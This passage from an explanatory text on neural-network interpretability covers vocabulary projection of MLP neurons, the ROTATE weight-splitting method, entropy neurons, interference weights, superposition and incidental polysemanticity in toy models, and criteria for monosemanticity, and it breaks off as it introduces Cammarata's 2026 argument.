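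Suppose that a neuron's activation is 3 and that its output vector has a dot product of 0.4 with the vector for "Paris". The neuron then adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the score of "Paris". Scores are on a logarithmic scale, so if nothing else changes, this multiplies the odds of "Paris" by e^1.2, or about 3.3. A probability of 10% would rise to 27%. This calculation ignores the final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes the scores. Only differences between scores matter, so a neuron that added 1.2 to every token's score would not change the probabilities. A gated neuron's activation can also be negative, which reverses its effect on the scores. At −3, the same neuron would make "Paris" less likely.

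*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) summarizes earlier studies that found some neurons whose token lists are easy to interpret because each neuron strongly promotes a small set of related tokens. Ablating such neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B made the models worse at producing knowledge about the corresponding concepts.

The list covers only a neuron's direct effect on the scores. If a neuron is in layer 5 of a 32-layer model, 27 more layers can process the vector it adds, and this indirect effect on the scores may be far larger. Vocabulary projection is therefore most reliable in the last few layers. Input weights can also be compared with token vectors, but the comparison makes sense only where the stream is still (or already) organized in roughly the same way as those vectors.

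Even in the last layer, a neuron can have a large direct effect and still matter little. On tokens where neuron 2123 of GPT-2 small is strongly active, the five "core" neurons that Balogh described account for 54% of the size of the last MLP layer's output, but removing them raised perplexity by only 0.2%. Removing ten other neurons, which account for 23%, raised it by 1.3%. The core neurons apparently push the output towards common words, which the rest of the residual stream already does.

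Balogh also tested whether the values in this layer hold facts. For 160 fill-in-the-blank prompts, he added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 neurons he had not named. The correct word ranked in the top ten for only 18 prompts. Most of these were phrases with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per", for which "second" ranked first. For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. He also switched off the 20 neurons per prompt that ranked highest in the search for "knowledge neurons". This raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, though it should have lowered it if those neurons stored the facts.

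These results are evidence against the idea that the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small supplies facts by itself, but they are weak evidence about keys and values elsewhere. Balogh accepts an earlier finding that middle MLP layers promote correct answers, and suggests that by the last layer attention has already brought those answers into the residual stream.

### Splitting a neuron's weights into parts

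Most neurons have a vocabulary projection with no obvious theme. Avrahamy and colleagues tried to separate such projections into several clearer ones, using the weights alone. Their method, ROTATE, relies on kurtosis, which measures how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values:

K = the average over all tokens of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴

where z is a token's score in the projection, μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron gives a score of 10 to ten tokens out of 1,000 and 0 to the rest, the kurtosis is about 98. The idea is that a vector with a single meaning should affect a few tokens strongly and most tokens hardly at all.

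As evidence, the paper compares neurons known to promote single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the concept neurons were already known for having clear projections, which tend to have high kurtosis.

The method splits a neuron's weight vector w as follows:

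1. Start with a random reflection of w, which gives a new vector v of the same length.
2. Adjust the reflection to minimize −λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(w, v), where K is the kurtosis of v's projection and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term rewards projections dominated by a few tokens. The second penalizes v for pointing in a different direction from w.
3. Keep v as one part, which the paper calls a vocabulary channel. Exclude the tokens that contributed most to its kurtosis, and repeat.

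The second term prevents the search from finding a vector with a clear meaning that has nothing to do with the neuron, and the exclusion step prevents it from finding the same channel repeatedly. The researchers ran the search 50 times for each weight vector. Together, the channels reproduced the original vector's direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match.

They tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model first described each channel, using its top tokens and some texts that activated it, so describing the channels requires text even though finding them doesn't. They then prompted a language model for 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron's average activation was significantly higher on the texts that fitted. In a second test, a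 language model was given a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five. For comparison, they also split the neurons using features from sparse autoencoders.

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels that passed the activation test | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Best autoencoder result | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
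| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Texts matched to the right channel | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Best autoencoder result | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Random baseline | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

ROTATE did better throughout, but more than half of the channels in Gemma failed the activation test. That test is not demanding, since a neuron can respond more strongly to a topic on average and still miss most examples of it. The autoencoders were also not an especially strong baseline, because they were trained to describe the residual stream, not to split up neurons.

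The team then removed single channels from the input weights. Removing the channel that best matched a text cut the neuron's activation on that text almost to zero, while removing a different channel hardly changed it. Some fall was certain in the first case, because the matching channel is by definition the one with the largest dot product with the current stream, and removing it subtracts an amount proportional to that dot product. The small effect of removing other channels is better evidence that the channels are separate parts.

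The researchers put the neuron's output vector into a prompt in place of a word and asked the model to describe it. Removing a channel from the vector cut the frequency of that channel's top tokens in the answers by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average. This shows that the model can separately decode the channels in an isolated vector, but it doesn't show that removing one would change ordinary text in the same way.

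Descriptions built from the channels also covered weaker activations better than descriptions based on top examples. A language model compared the channel-based descriptions with those Choi and colleagues published for 150 neurons in Llama. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, it chose the channel-based descriptions 63% to 69% of the time. These activations are still strong, but the result supports the idea that weights can reveal behaviour that a short list of top examples misses.

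ROTATE works best on neurons whose function relates to particular words. The researchers chose layers whose weights align well with the vocabulary, and found the largest gains in middle and late layers. A neuron that tracks position in a text might have no informative list of tokens, however one divides its weights.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons in the last layers of language models have large output weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. Gurnee and colleagues noticed them among the universal neurons of GPT-2. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work and reports them in several other models. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely its probability is spread over tokens.

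An entropy neuron's output vector points mostly in directions nearly perpendicular to every token's vector, so it has little direct effect on the token scores. But the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the output layer. When the neuron makes the stream larger in these directions, everything else in the stream becomes smaller after the division.

Suppose that the stream has a length of 10 before normalization and that the best token leads the only other likely token by 2 points. The model gives the best token odds of e² to 1, or a probability of about 88%. A neuron then adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the stream, in a direction that the output layer ignores. This increases the length to √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, so normalization divides the stream by a number 1.41 times as large. The lead shrinks from 2 to about 1.41, and the probability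 falls to 80%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident. If the stream already had a large component in that direction, a neuron that reduced it would make the model more confident.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by ablating the neurons while holding the normalization's divisor at its original value. Much of the neurons' effect on the predictions then disappeared. A researcher who relied on vocabulary projection would see only small numbers for every token and would probably conclude that the neurons do nothing. But the neurons' weights are large, which suggests that they do something, since training usually includes a penalty that would shrink useless weights.

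### Too many connections, and indirect ones

A large model has too many weights between neurons for anyone to read them all. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters but about 102 billion pairs of MLP neurons directly connected through the residual stream. Researchers usually look at the largest weights and ignore the rest. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the many small weights, and suspect that these could be important for neurons with several meanings. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues avoid the problem in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

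Many important connections also pass through intermediate layers. To study neurons two or more layers apart in InceptionV1, Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights along the way, ignoring the nonlinear functions between them. This made the purpose of some neurons clearer. For example, one neuron takes its input from several detectors that distinguish black and white from colour, and the multiplied weights showed that together they detect an absence of colour in the centre.

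But the method gave the wrong answer for neurons that detect the boundaries of objects. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, regardless of which side is which. Fine detail on the left therefore excites the neuron through one set of intermediate detectors and inhibits it through another. Multiplying out the weights cancels these two effects, making fine detail appear irrelevant. In the network, ReLU usually leaves only one set of detectors active, so the effects don't cancel.

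Attention causes similar mistakes in transformers. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a transformer with a single block, 4,096 possible tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 learned features and calculated all the connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores. One feature is active on line breaks in blocks of computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it detects positions. However, position also affects the feature through attention, and this almost exactly cancels the direct effect.

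The line break has only a small positive weight to the feature. The feature's main input comes through attention to earlier tokens that are typical of code, such as "public". Attention provides similar input at spaces, but strong negative weights from spaces to the feature keep it mostly inactive there. The feature therefore responds to line breaks largely because its weights suppress the alternatives. A researcher who looked only for large positive weights would have missed both the input from attention and the suppression.

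### Large weights that never help

A connection can be large even if the network never uses it. When Turner and colleagues' model reads the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict the final "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any possible next token is the one to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the prediction worse.

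The model has such weights because its tokens and features share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. Thousands of vectors can't all be at right angles to each other in that space, so most pairs have a nonzero dot product, and each dot product acts as a connection. Training can make the useful connections strong, but it can't set all the others to zero at the same time. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the unwanted connections interference weights. When they trained two copies of a very small model from different random starting points, the useful weights were similar in both, while the interference weights were unrelated. Comparing copies could therefore help tell the two kinds apart, although retraining a large model would be very expensive.

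Turner and colleagues instead measured how much each connection changes the model's output probabilities on real text, which they call its effectiveness, and how much the model's prediction error rises when they remove the connection, which they call its helpfulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When they ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and both often follow "IN" in text.

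Large weights are sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. For another feature, which responds mainly to the ends of French words, the largest weights led to Arabic script. The size of the weights does not distinguish the two cases, so researchers need to check the weights against real text. This removes part of the original advantage of weights, which was that researchers could interpret them without running the model on any data.

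Removing the useless connections would probably still leave millions to read. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01, compared with a final training error of about 3.3. But there are 331 million connections in total, and 47.6% of a sample of 7,765 were helpful on average. Even counting only those that were clearly helpful, tens of millions would remain in a model with 2.9 million parameters. The sample also suggests that 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit.

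Turner and colleagues think better units would help more than better ways of choosing which weights to keep. Parameter decomposition methods look for such units by splitting up the weights themselves. Olah, Turner and Conerly say avoiding interference weights was also a main reason their team began tracing connections separately for each prompt. In that approach, a connection matters only if the units at both ends are active.

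### One weight, 25 links

Weights are also harder to interpret when the neurons they connect have several meanings. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them applies to all 25 pairs of meanings.

Suppose the first neuron responds to Korean text and academic citations, among other things, and one of the second neuron's five functions is to predict Korean word endings. A weight of 0.5 between them is useful when the text is Korean. But if a citation raises the first neuron's activation to 4, the weight adds 2 to the second neuron's sum, just as it would if Korean text had raised the activation to 4. A single weight can't be positive for the Korean link and zero for the other 24.

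The network can correct this mistake through another neuron. A third neuron might respond to citations but not to Korean, and have a weight of −0.5 to the second neuron. If its activation on the citation is also 4, the two contributions cancel. The network then has, in practice, a link from Korean text to Korean endings but none from citations to Korean endings, even though the weight from the first neuron to the second is the same in both cases. To discover this, a researcher would have to examine all the second neuron's incoming weights together and know which features activate each earlier neuron.

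InceptionV1's car detector is an example of this problem. In the next layer, the network spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly respond to other things, particularly dogs, rather than devoting a neuron to cars. Someone who knew these neurons only as dog detectors would conclude from the weights that the network treats wheels and windows as evidence of a dog. To make sense of the weights, they would have to learn from the neurons' activations that they also respond to cars.

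## Why would a network give one neuron several unrelated jobs?

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more useful features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions for them. A language model could benefit from a separate feature for every well-known person, town, phrase and programming function. But each of these is absent from nearly all text, so a neuron reserved for one would almost always be inactive. Sharing neurons avoids this waste but causes interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active too.

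InceptionV1's dog neurons, which also carry information about cars, fit this account. So do neurons in ResNet50, another image classifier. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. However, superposition is only one hypothesis about how such neurons arise. Chance at the start of training can also produce them, even in a network with more neurons than it needs.

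### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2022 on networks so small that they could inspect every weight. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S makes the features sparse, meaning rarely active. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

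h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is that feature's direction in the m-dimensional space. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, and b is a list of biases. Training minimizes

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so errors on important features cost more.

In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, no matter how often the features were zero.

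The loss shows why the ReLU matters. Without it, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first term falls as each feature's direction approaches a length of 1, so representing more features lowers it. The second term measures interference and rises whenever two directions are not perpendicular. In the linear network, representing an extra feature always raises the second term as much as it lowers the first. With a ReLU, negative interference adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns the resulting negative outputs into zero.

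### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose three features have directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and that every bias is zero. Elhage and colleagues found triangles like this in trained networks, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, use one as an example. The directions are

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

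and the dot product of any two is −0.5.

If feature 1 has value 1 and the other two are 0, then h = (1, 0). The dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0. The network has recovered all three values exactly from two numbers.

If features 1 and 2 are both active at 1, each loses 0.5 to interference from the other. The dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the output is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network still identifies the right two features but halves their values. If all three are active at 1, their directions add up to zero, so h is the same as when no feature is active, and no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

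How often this matters depends on sparsity. If three features are each independently active on 5% of inputs, two or more coincide on about 0.7% of inputs, compared with half of inputs if each is active 50% of the time.

We can compare the triangle with a network that stores two features exactly and always outputs the average value of the third, assuming that every active feature has a value of 1. When each feature is active 5% of the time, the average squared error, summed over the three features, is 0.0475 for the two-feature network and about 0.004 for the triangle, roughly a twelfth as much. When each feature is active 50% of the time, the triangle is worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25.

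Each coordinate of h now carries several features. Written out,

h₁ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

h₂ = 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃

so the first coordinate responds to all three features and the second to two. If we rotated the three directions by 15 degrees, both coordinates would respond to all three, and the outputs would be exactly the same. This is possible because the hidden layer is linear, with no nonlinear function applied to h. Its coordinates are therefore not true neurons, and the number of features that each one carries depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. But no rotation could leave every coordinate with just one feature, because there are three features and only two coordinates.

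Large layers have much more room for this. A space with 10,000 dimensions has at most 10,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.01 in size. If 100 other features are each active at 1, their total interference with any one feature is typically about 0.1, which a modest negative bias can remove.

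### The same experiment with real neurons

To study true neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). They trained networks with ten features and five neurons 1,000 times at each level of sparsity and examined the run with the lowest loss. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When they were active 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. At 5% to 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic and together represented eight features. At 4% or less, the network represented all ten features, each with a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

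The hidden ReLU doesn't help this network and only restricts how it can store the features. If the hidden layer has a bias, the network learns to keep every neuron positive, so the ReLU has no effect. The team therefore ran another experiment in which the network had to output the absolute value of each feature, with inputs between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network without superposition needs two neurons per feature, so the 40 neurons in this experiment could handle only 20 of the 100 features that way. All the neurons were monosemantic when features were active 30% of the time or more. A few became slightly polysemantic at 10%, and all of them were highly polysemantic at 0.1%.

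At intermediate levels, the same network contained both kinds of neuron, and the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many other neurons had one large input weight and several small ones. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from several features. This may explain why descriptions based on a neuron's top examples fail at lower activations.

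A trained network can compute with neurons that several features share. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 from feature A and −0.5 from feature B, and output weights of 0.5 to A's output and 2 to B's. When A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron's activation is 2, so it correctly adds 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's, which should be zero. Another neuron in the trained network strongly inhibits B's output in this case, and the final ReLU sets any negative result to zero. When B is −1 and A is 0, the shared neuron correctly adds 1 to B's output and adds only 0.25 to A's.

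Whether training finds such solutions depends on the task and the loss. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which 50 neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. In an early version, the network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but later work traced this advantage to a quirk of the set-up that mixed the features together in the target output. With that quirk removed and the ordinary squared error as the loss, the network computed half the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers instead raised errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute ten to twelve features. Language models train on a different loss again, so we can't use these experiments to predict how much their neurons share. Elhage and colleagues say it is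 very unclear which of their own results apply to real networks.

### Dividing up the dimensions

In Elhage and colleagues' networks with 20 and 80 features, the less important features were the first to share dimensions as sparsity increased, and the most important ones kept their own for longer. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain this by treating dimensions as a limited budget. They define the capacity of a feature as

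Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum includes the feature itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the triangle, each feature has 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3, and the three add up to 2. In a pair of opposite directions, each has 1/2. The capacities in a layer can never add up to more than its number of dimensions.

To minimize the loss, a network should allocate capacity where it reduces the loss most. Some features are so important that they would merit more capacity even after getting a full dimension, so each gets its own. Others don't merit even a small share, so the network ignores them. Features in between share dimensions, but only if returns diminish, meaning that the first half of a dimension given to a feature reduces the loss more than the second half. If returns increase, it is always better to represent one feature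 fully than two features partly.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features, using neurons that square their inputs. Sharing occurs only if the features have a kurtosis k above 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature with importance v then shares dimensions if

2λ / (k − 1) < v < λ

where λ is a threshold that depends on all the features and the number of dimensions. Above λ, the feature gets its own dimension, and below the lower limit it gets nothing. Rare features have high kurtosis because they are nearly always zero and occasionally far from it. If the features are active 5% of the time and follow a bell curve when active, k is 60, and those with an importance anywhere between about λ/30 and λ share. If they are always active, k is 3 and the range is empty.

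This explains why sparsity leads to sharing, but capacity measures a feature's share of dimensions, not of neurons. The output of Scherlis and colleagues' network depends only on the sum of the neurons' squared values, which stays the same if we rotate the hidden layer. A feature can therefore have a whole dimension to itself and still be spread over several neurons. The exact threshold applies only to this loss and to independent features.

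Correlations between features also change the arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found that networks usually gave perpendicular directions to features that tend to occur together, and gave opposite directions to features that never do, which keeps interference harmless. The arrangement can also change abruptly. In a network with five features in a pentagon, making one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others collapsed the pentagon into two opposite pairs, and the network dropped the rare feature.

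### Evidence from language models

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so researchers choose properties of text and look for them. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for over 100 properties, such as the language of a document, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each property they trained sparse probes, simple classifiers that use only k of the neurons in an MLP layer, and varied k. If one neuron is dedicated to a property, a probe with k = 1 should do about as well as one with more neurons. If several polysemantic neurons represent the property together, a probe that uses only one of them will give many false alarms, and adding a few more neurons should make it much more accurate.

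In early layers, the team found many neurons that were active on large collections of unrelated phrases. Single neurons detected the phrase "social security" poorly, for example, but a small combination of them could pick it out. Suppose three neurons are each active on "social security" and on 1% of other phrases. If their other phrases are unrelated, all three will be active by chance on only about one phrase in a million.

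In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code. This difference is roughly what we would expect from the toy networks. A particular two-word phrase is extremely rare, and two such phrases can't both end at the same token, so interference between them does little harm. But Python code can continue for thousands of tokens, and any feature that shared the Python neuron would suffer interference throughout.

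Toy networks in superposition use large weights and negative biases to filter out interference. The team also looked for this pattern in the Pythia models, whose weights suggested much more superposition in the first quarter of MLP layers than in the rest. In larger models, properties were concentrated in fewer neurons on average, but not consistently. Some properties gained a dedicated neuron, some split into narrower ones, and others stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern.

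These results show that real models spread some features over polysemantic neurons, but they are weaker evidence about why. A shortage of neurons is plausible because there are far more possible phrases than neurons, but the experiment didn't count how many phrases any layer represents. The evidence for dedicated neurons is also provisional, and the paper says it cannot establish conclusively that a neuron has only one meaning. A probe's score depends on the examples the researcher contrasts. If the dataset contains only politicians' names and random words, a neuron for people in general will look like a neuron for politicians.

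### Sharing by accident

A neuron can also end up with two features when the network has plenty of neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, describes how it happens in a small network similar to Elhage and colleagues' original one. The network has n features and at least n hidden neurons, and training penalizes the total size of its activations.

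At the start of training, every feature has a small random weight to every neuron. Training then increases each weight in proportion to its current size, because representing the feature is useful, while a penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one with the largest weight at the start.

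With m neurons, the chance that two given features start with the same favourite neuron is 1/m. If their weights to it have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output then keeps them apart, so nothing in training separates them. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is

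n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/4m

The researchers tested this formula with 256 features and found that it fitted well. It predicts 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 neurons, and 4 in a network of 4,096, which has sixteen times as many neurons as features. The predicted number falls below one only when the network has more than 16,384 neurons.

The set-up favours shared neurons because only one feature is active in each training example, so two features that share a neuron never conflict. A commenter on the report predicted that the number of shared neurons would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed this was worth testing but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They also acknowledge that the penalty they used is uncommon in modern networks, though *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise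 in the neurons can have the same effect.

The hidden layer in this network is linear, so its neurons can take negative values. A gated neuron can also use its negative side this way, unlike an ordinary ReLU neuron. This kind of accidental sharing would therefore produce gated neurons whose positive and negative poles have unrelated meanings, and interpreting the poles separately would remove the confusion.

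### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Features can also be perpendicular to each other but at an angle to the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, but a 45-degree rotation recovers both without interference. Shi and colleagues don't count this as superposition, and Scherlis and colleagues mention it as a separate cause that they did not study.

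*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* goes further and treats polysemanticity in general as a result of describing activations in the wrong coordinates. This explains the residual stream well, because its coordinates are arbitrary, but it explains neurons less well, because rotating a layer of neurons changes what it computes. ResNet50's lipstick and boar neuron comes after a ReLU, so a free choice of coordinates can't explain it. Training may still favor aligning features with neurons only weakly when features are rare. Mixing two features in one neuron mostly causes errors when both are active, and if that rarely happens, random noise in training could have more influence on where the features end up.

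Sometimes the computation itself requires a mixture. A layer can calculate the product of two numbers using

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

with some neurons approximating the first square and others the second. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic, although the layer has only two quantities to represent. One could reply that x + y is the true feature. Similarly, a neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would respond when the gas gets warmer and when two gases mix, which would look like two unrelated jobs to anyone who didn't know the concept of entropy.

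A neuron can also seem to have several jobs because it responds to a word with several senses. If it responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money, its only job may be to detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier work on polysemanticity had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form.

All of these cases assume that a feature is a direction and that its strength is the distance along it. A network could instead use a nonlinear code, in which, for example, an activation near 2 stands for one thing and an activation near 6 for another. Elhage and colleagues expect such codes to be rare, because a later neuron couldn't pick out one of the two meanings with a single weighted sum. But some evidence suggests that features aren't always just directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) found that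 scaling up all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1, which leaves their direction unchanged, altered what later layers represented. Shi and colleagues also cite studies of language models in which some quantities follow a curve through the space of activations and some concepts take up several dimensions.

In the most extreme case, a network has no separate features to find. Ten neurons that are each either on or off can give a different code to each of 1,024 memorized items. Each neuron is on for 512 of the items, which may have no more in common than people whose phone numbers have an even third digit. Mathematicians use codes like this to prove how much a small network could memorize. Their constructions often require weights more precise than a computer normally stores, so training probably doesn't find those solutions. A rougher version could still appear in networks that memorize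 a lot of unrelated data.

### Telling the causes apart

A list of the inputs that activate a neuron can't distinguish these causes, so researchers need evidence about the whole layer. The most direct test of superposition is to count features. If a single decoder can recover more features from a layer than the layer has neurons, at least some of those features must overlap. Counting features in a trained model requires a trustworthy list of them. Sparse autoencoders learn candidate features from activations, but the researcher sets how many they learn, so the number of candidates alone isn't evidence of superposition.

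The choice of decoder also affects the count. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two independent features are stored in opposite directions along one dimension. The best linear decoder explains only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are, while a ReLU decoder gets closer to perfect as they become rarer. A weak result from a linear probe could therefore mean that a feature is absent, in superposition, or in a nonlinear code. A strong result can also mislead, because Shi and colleagues report that a linear readout can detect whether any given pair of inputs is active even in a suitable layer with random weights. Researchers therefore need to compare a trained model with an untrained one, and intervene on the feature to check whether the model uses it.

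Features that are perpendicular to each other but at an angle to the neurons are easier to identify, because some rotation of the layer would give each feature its own coordinate. No rotation can do this for features in superposition, or for an accidental pair, whose two features lie along the same neuron's axis.

Training wider networks should help to distinguish superposition from accidental sharing. Suppose a task requires exactly 1,000 features. If a shortage of neurons were the only cause of sharing, it should end once a layer has about 1,000 neurons. The formula for accidental sharing predicts about 250 shared neurons in a layer of 1,000, and about 25 in a layer of 10,000. The results would be hard to interpret for language models because larger models also learn more features, so a wider layer might have just as many features per neuron as a narrow one.

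Another option is to train the same network again from different random starting weights. Accidental pairs should change each time, but some combinations should recur if they come from superposition, because correlations in the data influence which features share a direction. Researchers could also vary weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that varying weight decay reliably changed the degree of superposition in toy networks.

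*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests repairing a neuron that represents two features by copying it, halving both copies' outgoing weights so that the network's output stays the same, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and continuing training. If the features shared the neuron by accident, each copy might take over one of them. The repair could also serve as a test of whether the sharing was accidental, but the extra neuron would relieve a real shortage of neurons too, so a clean split wouldn't show which cause was responsible. Removing an unused neuron at the same time would make the test fairer by keeping the total constant.

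A neuron's full range of activations can reveal a nonlinear code. If one meaning appears only at moderate activations and disappears at high ones, the neuron's activation can't simply measure how strongly a feature is present. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, by contrast, a neuron's secondary features appear at lower activations only because their weights are smaller, and they add to the main feature when both are present. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by combining two meanings that each activate the neuron in a single text. Under superposition, the combined text should activate the neuron more strongly than either meaning alone, as long as both weights are positive. Under a code based on ranges, the sum of the two activations could represent something else.

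## Do most neurons in large models have one meaning?

Researchers who disagree about this are often applying different tests. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit is monosemantic:

1. The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
2. It reliably detects a particular concept.
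3. A short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour.
4. It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
5. It doesn't divide into smaller components.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct meets some of these criteria and fails others. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it adds the token "John" in two unrelated facts, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Texts on these topics aren't a coherent set of inputs. The neuron isn't a reliable detector of either topic, since someone who used it to find biblical text would also pick up text about passwords. But its output has a very short description ("adds 'John'"), and on that description it has one causal role. The automatic description from Choi and colleagues, which covers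 only what activates the neuron, doesn't mention John.

Whether this neuron divides into smaller components depends on what we want to explain. We could split it into a "John" for software and a "John" for the Gospels. This split wouldn't help us predict the next word, because both parts would do the same thing, but it might help us explain how the model keeps the two facts separate.

For this reason, the ICML paper judges whether a unit should be split relative to a chosen level of detail. It defines monosemanticity by only two criteria. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at that level. The remaining criteria either provide inconclusive evidence or describe qualities that make a unit easier for people to understand. By this standard, the John neuron could well be monosemantic.

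### The cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata co-wrote both *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that described InceptionV1's neurons, and the 2023 OpenAI paper that used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. On 15 October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for polysemantic neurons.

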